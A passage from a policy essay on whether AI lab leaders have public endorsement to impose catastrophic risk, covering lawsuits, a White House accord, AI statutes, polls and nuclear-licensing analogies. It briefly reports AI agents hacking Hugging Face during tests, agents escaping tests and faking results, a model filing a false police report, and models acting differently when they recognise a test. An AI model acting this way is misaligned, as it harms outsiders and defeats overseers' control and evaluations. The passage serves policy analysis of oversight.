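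Repair includes finding out what went wrong so that it doesn't happen to somebody else. OpenAI plans stronger isolation, more monitoring and a central process for responding to incidents. Publishing the warnings it missed also counts in its favour, since doing so embarrassed the company and gave Bonta material. But OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the weeks in which its leaders could have prevented the attack.

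METR has since urged labs to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to run the models and analyse their training data. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

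California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, restore money or property, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation responsible, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But a court might count many more violations, and giving up profits could cost much more.

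Duties to make amends are adequate for a damaged dock and perhaps for a hacked company, but not for a catastrophe, which no lab could pay for. Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might not be able to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A promise to make amends therefore can't make it permissible to run a risk of that size.

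### The lawsuit to halt development

The complaint comes from a lawsuit that seeks to stop the labs before such a harm occurs. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar all five from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research toward such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

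The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, the same statute Bonta used four days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that five practices are unlawful, including pursuing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also allege that an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder.

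A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups therefore say the dangers of AI forced them to divert resources from other work. California's supreme court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, in a case a doctors' association brought against an insurer. A person who fears for her life but hasn't spent anything would probably have no case.

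Much of the plaintiffs' evidence consists of the leaders' own warnings. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. These statements make it hard for either man to plead ignorance. They are weaker evidence that the next model in particular will do harm. If courts punish frank warnings, lab leaders will also have reason to give fewer.

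The plaintiffs also reject the race defence, writing that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. But stopping could make things worse, since the order would bind five American companies and leave Chinese ones free to continue. In its own case against OpenAI, Florida has asked for a narrower order against developing new models without outside oversight, which is closer to what a medical review board does.

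Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed a voluntary White House accord on safety checks in September. When Florida made its request, Pusateri said OpenAI wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". The nonprofits' suit partly meets that objection because it names five companies.

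As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims, and Florida's motion was pending. A separate suit, based on a different legal theory, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

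## Whether the public has endorsed the role

A judge can order a company to stop, but she can't accept a danger on everyone else's behalf. That takes public endorsement, the second of the three conditions, and arguments about whether lab leaders have it often mix up four things:

- **Tolerating** an activity means leaving it alone, whether out of approval, ignorance or a failure to agree on what to do.
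- **Regulating** it means setting rules for people who may do it anyway. A town that bans loud music after eleven hasn't asked anyone to hold a party.
- **Authorising** it means that somebody who could have said no lets a particular person do a particular thing.
- **Endorsing** it goes further, because the public accepts the role itself, with its powers, and not just one act or one holder.

In 1954 the US Congress endorsed the role of nuclear operator by voting to let private companies run reactors under federal licences. When regulators license a particular plant, they authorise one company to run it. Officials can also authorise something the public never endorsed, as a panel did when it approved two risky flu projects in private.

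### Whether using a product is a vote for it

The simplest argument that the public has accepted the labs is that people use their products. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022, and hundreds of millions now use it every week. On this view, the market works like a continuous election. Consumers can also reject a product, and sometimes bystanders can too. Google stopped selling its Glass smart glasses to the public in January 2015, after two years of complaints from people about being filmed by strangers.

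A customer who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes and uses it anyway has accepted those mistakes. But nobody asked her whether the company should train a successor that can break into computers. Her decision to use the chatbot also doesn't show that her neighbour consents. Ireland banned smoking in pubs in 2004, when cigarettes were selling well, to protect bar staff who had no say in whether customers smoked. Bystanders who disliked Google Glass could at least see the camera, but someone whom a model might endanger usually doesn't know it exists until after its release, if then.

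A better argument appeals to real elections. Donald Trump won in 2024 on a platform that promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, so American voters chose a government that wanted fewer restrictions. Unlike a purchase, an election binds people who chose differently, and Nagel's account of endorsement doesn't require each person to agree. But the platform had only a few lines on AI and didn't mention catastrophic risk, and most voters were thinking about prices or immigration, so it's hard to treat their votes as acceptance of a chance of mass death.

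In an interview broadcast on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one," Amodei replied. "Honestly, no one." He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave this as one reason he had always favoured regulation. Bakers and surgeons are unelected too, so his answer isn't damning in itself, but it matters because lab leaders decide how much danger the rest of the world should live with.

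### The White House accord

The American government made its most direct statement about the role on 29 September 2026, when Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Brockman for OpenAI, alongside the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Other executives attended without signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

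The accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company undertakes to put four layers of control around its models:

1. It monitors their capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
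3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards. The accord has no legal force, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reports that he also praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

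These terms are all duties, but none requires a company to hold back a model or lets an outsider block one, so the accord authorises nothing. It isn't regulation either, since a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

A lab leader could still argue that the document shows endorsement, because an elected president signed it. It takes for granted that these companies will build the technology, and it makes each of them "responsible for developing its own technology safely". That is a kind of official recognition, but Trump signed the document with the companies that impose the risk, and no legislature voted on it. Ministers also wanted the Chalk River reactor running, and Keen was right to think that their wishes weren't enough until Parliament voted.

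The comparison with a constitution fails for a similar reason. The states could reject the US Constitution, as Rhode Island's voters did in 1788, two years before the state joined. But nobody outside the White House meeting had a chance to reject the accord.

The promises may still do some good, since an independent auditor with real access could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or played down. But the fourth layer may add little at Meta, where Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so they don't seem to have thought the accord settled the matter.

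### What the statutes permit

Legislators have done more than the White House to decide what labs must do. The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the member states' governments approved it two months later. The Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations does. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

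This is a real power to refuse, and an elected parliament gave it to the officials who hold it. It is the closest any of these laws comes to authorisation. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, and recalling the model can't undo a disaster it has already caused.

American states have mostly required disclosure. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation can cost it up to $1 million. The legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Illinois has passed its own law on frontier developers.

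New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed in December to sign the bill after legislative leaders accepted amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and the final law omits the ban.

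These laws are the best evidence lab leaders have that the public has endorsed their role. Elected legislators considered catastrophic risk, defined it numerically, and let the companies continue under certain rules, which shows more approval than silence would. New York's legislators even considered a ban.

But legislators can make rules for a dangerous practice without accepting the danger. American law requires anyone selling or renting out a house built before 1978 to disclose any lead paint they know of. A landlord who hands over the form has obeyed the law, but that doesn't make it permissible for him to let a child be poisoned. The state laws are similar, because they require a developer to publish how it will decide what risk is acceptable but leave the decision to the developer. When Parliament voted on Chalk River, it was deciding about a particular reactor and had the regulator's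 estimate of the danger. No legislature has yet voted on a particular model, or on a level of risk that a lab may impose.

### What people say when pollsters ask

Polls can't refuse anything, but they can test the claim that the public has quietly accepted what the labs do.

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half said they were more concerned than excited, 10 percent were more excited than concerned, and 38 percent felt both equally. That spring, Gallup had asked 3,128 adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty percent wanted it to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

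A third survey dealt more directly with whether to build superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or shouldn't be developed at all. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation.

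The institute wants a ban and paid for the poll, so its figures deserve some caution. "Until it is proven safe" is also an easy option to choose because it doesn't mention any drawback to waiting. Gallup's question did mention a drawback, and the answers were still lopsided. But most people in the same survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and they might have chosen differently if the question had set safety rules against that lead. All three surveys predate the Hugging Face attack. None included a question about whether the heads of AI companies should be the ones to decide, so the results don't show that the public has rejected the role, though they do make it hard to interpret people's silence as approval.

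In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that such AI could be developed safely and controllably. Within days tens of thousands of people had signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

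The signatories were self-selected, so their number doesn't measure public opinion. The statement matters more because it would shift the burden of proof. It would bar everyone from building until the public had agreed, while current law lets a lab build unless somebody stops it.

Defenders of the labs can object that nobody has voted for the ban either, and that a ban has victims too. If superintelligence could cure a disease, people who die of it during the ban lose that chance without having consented. This is a fair objection to a ban imposed by a campaign group, but it is less troubling if a legislature passes the ban, because then a public body has made the choice and can reverse it. Lifting a mistaken ban would come too late for some people, but after a mistaken release there may be nobody left to reverse it. The statement's weak point is that it doesn't explain how to measure "buy-in".

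### Why individual consent becomes a veto

An alternative to polls is to ask for each person's consent, as medical researchers do. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) shows why this fails outside medicine. If nobody may expose you to a risk without your agreement, you can forbid everyone else to drive in your town, and they can forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke harms their lungs. Everyone blocks everyone else, which results in "a society of stalemates".

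Philosophers often ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions, which is called hypothetical consent. Hansson doesn't think this helps, because people have different attitudes to risk and there is no single rule they would all adopt. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, has said that he would accept up to a 2 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, given what it might save us from. A parent of small children might accept no such chance and a man with a terminal illness might accept a larger one, and none of the three would be obviously irrational.

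If the race defence is sound, it avoids this problem, because both the parent and the dying man would face a lower risk. They have no such shared interest when a lab asks them to accept a chance of extinction in exchange for a chance of new medicines.

*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, describes two principles behind such disagreements. The collectivist principle permits exposing someone to a risk if the benefits to her or to others are greater, which lets a company endanger a few people for the convenience of many. The individualist principle requires that the benefits to her alone be greater, which lets a small minority block nearly any project.

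Altman plainly stated the collectivist principle on 4 October 2026. When Politico asked him how OpenAI differs from Anthropic, he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this ...". Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) reports that he connected this with his preference for lighter regulation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* reports that he also contrasted it with the view that AI is so dangerous that one lab in San Francisco should keep it and hand out the benefits.

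Much of the reaction was abuse, but two politicians made better points. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said that Altman shouldn't be deciding which bad things humanity has to accept. Senator Bernie Sanders asked which bad things Altman meant, suggesting mass unemployment and mass extinction among others, according to Cybernews' *Sam Altman’s AI harms remark draws fierce backlash*.

Altman is right that societies accept some harm from useful technologies. Cars kill about 40,000 Americans a year, and few people want to ban them. He is also as free as anyone else to argue that the world should make a similar bargain with AI. But legislatures set the terms for cars, such as speed limits, driving tests and compulsory insurance, and they can change them. His remark would be troubling if he treated his own view as the world's decision. His reference to people "having the agency" also concerns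 those who use AI, but the harm may fall on someone else.

Altman has since answered part of Sanders's question. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reported that, in an interview with Fortune, he called a 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade unacceptable and said that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and wouldn't. Someone still has to decide where the limit lies in the wide range between a chatbot's bad advice and a 10 percent chance of extinction.

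The New Republic's *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* argues that chief executives are poor judges of this because they have a financial interest in the answer. That seems right, but the magazine overstates its case by claiming that their companies have no legal obligation to the public good, since OpenAI's agreement with California binds its directors to the mission on questions of safety.

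### What collective consent would need

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) starts with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, but Altman, he writes, had asked very few of his eight billion fellow humans, or perhaps none. Häggström accepts that the standard can't be each person's consent, as it is in medicine, because giving everyone a veto would have stopped most of the technological progress that made people richer. He concludes that the labs need democratic consent from the whole population, which would take election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who are well informed about it. He saw neither in August 2025.

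This test may be too demanding, since hardly any law could pass it. Congress allowed private nuclear reactors in 1954 without first fighting an election over nuclear power. Nagel's standard is more modest, but the present arrangement still fails it. It requires representatives who must face the voters to actually decide about the risk, with the power to say no and access to the facts, many of which are now held inside the labs.

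The public would also have to decide whether to accept the total risk across many releases, since agreeing to the first release doesn't mean agreeing to the rest. Häggström points out that if a company considers a 2 percent risk acceptable for one model, it will presumably accept the same risk for the next, and so will its rivals. At 2 percent each, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49 percent.

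Some countries have put contested technologies to a public vote, with mixed results. In 1978, just over half of Austrian voters rejected opening a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. The public can therefore refuse a technology even after a company has spent a fortune on it. Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, but all three options involved eventually giving it up, so voters who wanted to keep it had no option to support. Sweden still runs reactors today. Whoever drafts the question has great influence over the result, which is a reason not to let the labs draft it.

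Ireland's experience suggests that ordinary people can handle a hard question if given enough time. Starting in 2016, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people, chosen to be representative of the population, spent five weekends hearing evidence on abortion. The assembly recommended changing the constitution, and in 2018 two thirds of voters agreed.

Even a well-run vote may not be enough to justify a risk of extinction. If Austria had voted for its reactor, the losing side would have had to live with a licensed and inspected plant, but could have tried again at the next election. People who lose a vote about a risk of extinction may not get another one. Nagel thought that a legitimate majority must respect the rights of the minority it outvotes, so there may be levels of risk that no majority can accept for everybody else. Chalk River's one-in-a-thousand figure was for a local accident, and nobody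 has shown that a vote could make the same odds acceptable for the death of everyone.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

It can seem presumptuous for the unelected leaders of an AI lab to refuse an elected government, as Anthropic's did in February 2026. The company had sold Claude to the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, under contracts that prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had told his staff to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave the company three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

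On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government could also stop its contractors from using them. The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on the first law and found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order under the second law by two votes to one.

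The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers "any person" who might manipulate it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority in Washington therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. According to the government's evidence, Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges found that fear reasonable and gave the government the benefit of the doubt because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented,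 thought the second law required malicious intent too.

The majority also decided that the department acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. It excused the department's failure to follow some mandatory procedures as harmless. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged this ruling. The order under the second law remained in force, and the California court's injunction still blocked the order under the first.

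Amodei doesn't seem to have needed a role permission to refuse. A freelance translator may decline to work on military interrogations, even if they are lawful and an elected government wants them. She doesn't need an office to do this, or even to be right about the interrogations. A company that refuses to sell a product for certain uses is exercising much the same ordinary liberty. The public's acceptance of the government doesn't oblige every supplier to help with everything the government may lawfully do. Declining to help usually leaves people no worse off than if the supplier had never existed, so it doesn't need the justification that endangering them does.

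The department's best reply is that elected officials and the courts decide what is lawful in war, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over operations. This would be a strong objection if Anthropic had switched Claude off during a battle, since even a surgeon who is free to turn down a patient may not leave halfway through the operation. But the company had stated its limits in the contract, and the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The remaining disagreement was mostly about terms of sale, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.

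The liberty would shrink if every capable lab imposed the same limits, because the government would have no alternative supplier and a handful of executives would in effect be setting military policy. Congress has partly provided for that situation through the Defense Production Act, which lets a president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. A lab leader who disobeyed a valid order under the Act would have to justify herself as a conscientious objector, as anyone else would.

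Hegseth was the one who relied on a role permission in this dispute. A private customer can stop buying from Anthropic, but can't bar other companies from using its products in their work. Hegseth could do that because Congress had already passed laws setting out when an official may exclude a supplier, and because judges could overrule him, as one did in August. No comparable statute gives lab leaders power to endanger the public, and no court reviews their decisions before they act.

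Anthropic's refusal doesn't strengthen its claim to run other risks. It may have protected Americans from surveillance, and some of them were probably grateful, but being grateful for the refusal doesn't mean they endorsed Anthropic's role. They also can't rely on the two prohibitions to last, because Anthropic wrote them into its own contracts and could agree to remove them, just as it removed its promise to pause.

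## Amodei's proposed AI law and what a regulated role could permit

On 30 November 2026, Amodei asked Congress for a statute, which would bind Anthropic more firmly than its own contracts do. The sequel to his September essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier of AI. Officials could stop a lab from releasing a model, or even from training it. No current statute makes a lab wait for anyone's approval, so the proposal is a good way to test which permissions a properly regulated role might carry.

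### The five principles

The law would have five parts:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess a new frontier model whenever it starts to train the model or use it internally, not just before release. It would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and would report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would look for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
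3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
4. **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds the next one with no human involved.
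5. **Capability thresholds.** An agency could block a model that passed a set level of capability without matching gains in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, points out that Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. Michael Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, writes in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that the testing powers and the thresholds together come close to "a license to train". That description seems right. A licence lets a named person do what others may not, so it is the obvious legal form for a role permission.

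Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he thinks a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that they gave the government no role in enforcing those limits.

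### What Anthropic already does, and how anyone would know

Anthropic has taken some steps towards these rules on its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. It has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

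*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical software blog Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders can't check the delay because they never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. Anthropic's registration document for its share sale had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. This partly helps Anthropic, because a false statement in such a document carries legal penalties. The blogger also accepts that the company did postpone something. The 14-day rule is harder to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

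Amodei admits that 14 days is much less than the law he proposes would require. He could defend the shorter wait by saying that a company waiting alone falls behind, while a law would make its rivals wait too. That is a fair point about competition, but it doesn't show that 14 days is long enough to find out whether a model is safe to build with.

### Rules shaped by the firms they bind

The most common criticism is that Anthropic is helping to write the rules that would govern it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the essay but judged the company by its lobbying. He noted that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened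 imminent catastrophe. Both terms conflict with what Amodei now recommends.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, fear a worse result, in which companies continue to act dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz agrees with much of the proposal but doubts that it would constrain companies in practice. He thinks a company could fill a required risk report with harmless text, and he says labs have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short to stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically.

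Firms and professions usually help to draft the rules of their trade because they know it best, as doctors did with the Declaration of Helsinki. So Anthropic's authorship isn't a decisive objection, provided that somebody else can amend the draft and enforce it. American nuclear power shows what goes wrong otherwise. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and policed the industry. Critics said that it neglected safety, and Congress abolished it and gave the policing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. To test Anthropic's intentions, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that the company then say publicly whether it supports it.

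Such a law isn't close. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump could veto a bill, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that he has dismissed calls for regulation. Some Democrats and their allies want to go much further than Amodei. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist.

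### How a nuclear licence works

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license a reactor only if it finds that the plant gives the public adequate protection. Its inspectors work on site, and in 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

In 1986 the commission also published numerical safety goals. One is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's existing risk of sudden accidental death, a limit of roughly one in two million per year. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer. The commission uses these numbers to judge its own regulations, and meeting them doesn't excuse an operator from any rule.

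The head of a nuclear company can therefore tell a worried neighbour, as no lab leader can, that elected representatives decided to allow reactors, that a public body decided how safe they must be, and that its inspectors can overrule her. This doesn't make an accident acceptable to its victims, but it gives her a reason to run the plant without having to win the argument about nuclear power again every day, just as Armani didn't have to reopen the argument about defence lawyers.

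Suppose Congress passed a strong version of Amodei's law, with an independent agency, public reports and real penalties. Lab leaders might claim five permissions under it: to keep security secrets, to agree with rivals to slow down, to run dangerous tests, to expose the public to a risk below an official limit, and to risk catastrophe on their own judgment. Each is worth testing against the three conditions.

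### Keeping security secrets

A lab has to keep some facts from people whom its models endanger, such as how it guards a model that could help someone make a pathogen. American law similarly forbids nuclear operators to publish the details of their defences against attack, but the regulator sees those details.

With an agency in that position, the permission would meet all three conditions. Someone with a duty to the public would know the secret, the legislature would have approved the arrangement, and a person at risk would have little reason to object, since publishing the plans would help thieves rather than her. A lab leader could then refuse to answer her questions without weighing each request separately, which makes this a full role permission.

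The permission would not cover keeping secrets from the agency. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. Employees had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission false information about earlier inspections, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The permission would also not cover keeping accidents or the agency's own estimate of the danger from the public, because outsiders need that information to judge whether the agency is doing its job.

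Companies also withhold information as commercially secret. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR found Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, but that the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. The agency could respect a company's ordinary interest in protecting its product from competitors, but that interest is a poor reason to keep the agency itself from seeing how fast the danger is growing.

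### Agreeing with rivals to slow down

An agreement between labs to train models more slowly looks much like the deal between petrol stations that competition law forbids. It would delay products people want and perhaps medicines they need. One current lawsuit accuses several labs of making such an agreement.

The reason for forbidding such agreements no longer holds, though, when competition itself endangers outsiders. Heath's defence of competition, for example, depends on companies not pushing their costs onto strangers. But it is hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel, because the companies would describe both in the same way. American law already has a method for this in the Defense Production Act, which lets officials sponsor and supervise agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Medical suppliers used it in 2020 to coordinate scarce protective equipment during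 the pandemic.

This is probably the strongest of the five candidates. The agency could attend the meetings, limit the agreement to safety and end it once the reason for it had passed. Customers would lose something, but the agreement would also protect them. A lab does not need permission to slow down on its own.

### Running dangerous tests

MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the attacks of summer 2026 show a need to regulate AI research. They point out that the harm came from experiments on models that the companies hadn't yet released, so rules about release wouldn't have prevented it. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for such experiments.

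The history of nuclear power supports them. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 began with a safety test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The managers treated the test as an electrical question, and nobody had properly reviewed what it might do to the reactor. The test had a good purpose and its result would have been useful, but that did not make it permissible.

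Under Amodei's rules, a company would have to assess a model when first using it internally, and an agency could stop the test. This resembles review of medical research, except that the people an escaped agent might attack can't opt out. The agency should therefore require tested isolation, an alarm and a limit on what the model can reach.

With those checks, lab leaders could have permission to run tests that leave a small risk to outsiders. They still couldn't aim a model at a stranger's computers without consent, and they would have to make amends if one got in by accident.

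### Exposing the public to a risk below a ceiling

The agency might also set a ceiling on catastrophic risk and let companies release any model below it. Häggström considers what a chance of one in a million would mean for a model that could kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 deaths,

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat this as a proof that the release would be wrong. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can give absurd results, as in Pascal's Wager, where a minute chance of infinite reward outweighs everything else. But he thinks the figure deserves serious weight.

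The American goal for reactors would be a bad model for such a ceiling. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a one in two million chance of being killed each year, the expected toll is one death every 200 years. If an AI system exposed everybody on Earth to the same individual risk, the expected toll would be 4,000 deaths a year, and the deaths would all come at once. So an AI agency would have to limit the size of a disaster as well as each person's risk.

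The number of releases matters just as much. Aaronson meant his 2 percent limit, which he calls his "Faust parameter", to cover AI development as a whole. A regulator who applied it to each release would make a catastrophe slightly more likely than not over 35 independent releases. To keep the total at 2 percent, each release could carry only about one chance in 1,700:

| Risk per release | Expected deaths per release | Chance of catastrophe over 35 releases |
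|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | about 1 in 29,000 |
| about 1 in 1,700 | about 4.6 million | 2% |
| 2% | 160 million | about 51% |

The releases wouldn't be independent. If every model shared one flaw, it would either cause a disaster early or not at all, and the total would be lower than 51 percent. Amodei would also object to treating the risk as fixed. He rejects the idea that AI developers are rolling "grim cosmic dice" and thinks that careful choices can make the risks very small. He may be right, and a ceiling is compatible with his view, but he would have to show that his choices have had that effect.

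No lab leader could set the ceiling for herself, because the thirty-five releases would come from several companies, and the total risk could be intolerable even if each company kept to a limit that sounded modest. Somebody has to set a limit for the whole industry and decide how much of it each company may use, and only a public authority could do that legitimately. A lab leader who received a share would have a permission that a skilled stranger couldn't have, because the stranger's private experiment would use up part of the limit that nobody had given her.

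Whether anyone could measure the risk well enough is much less certain. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails and from that how often a reactor core might melt, yet they have still made embarrassing mistakes. A US government study in 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary, partly because it played down the uncertainty, and two months later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island. AI testers know far less about how their systems fail. Häggström points out that no set of tests can cover every situation a released model will meet, and that a capable model might behave differently because it recognises a test.

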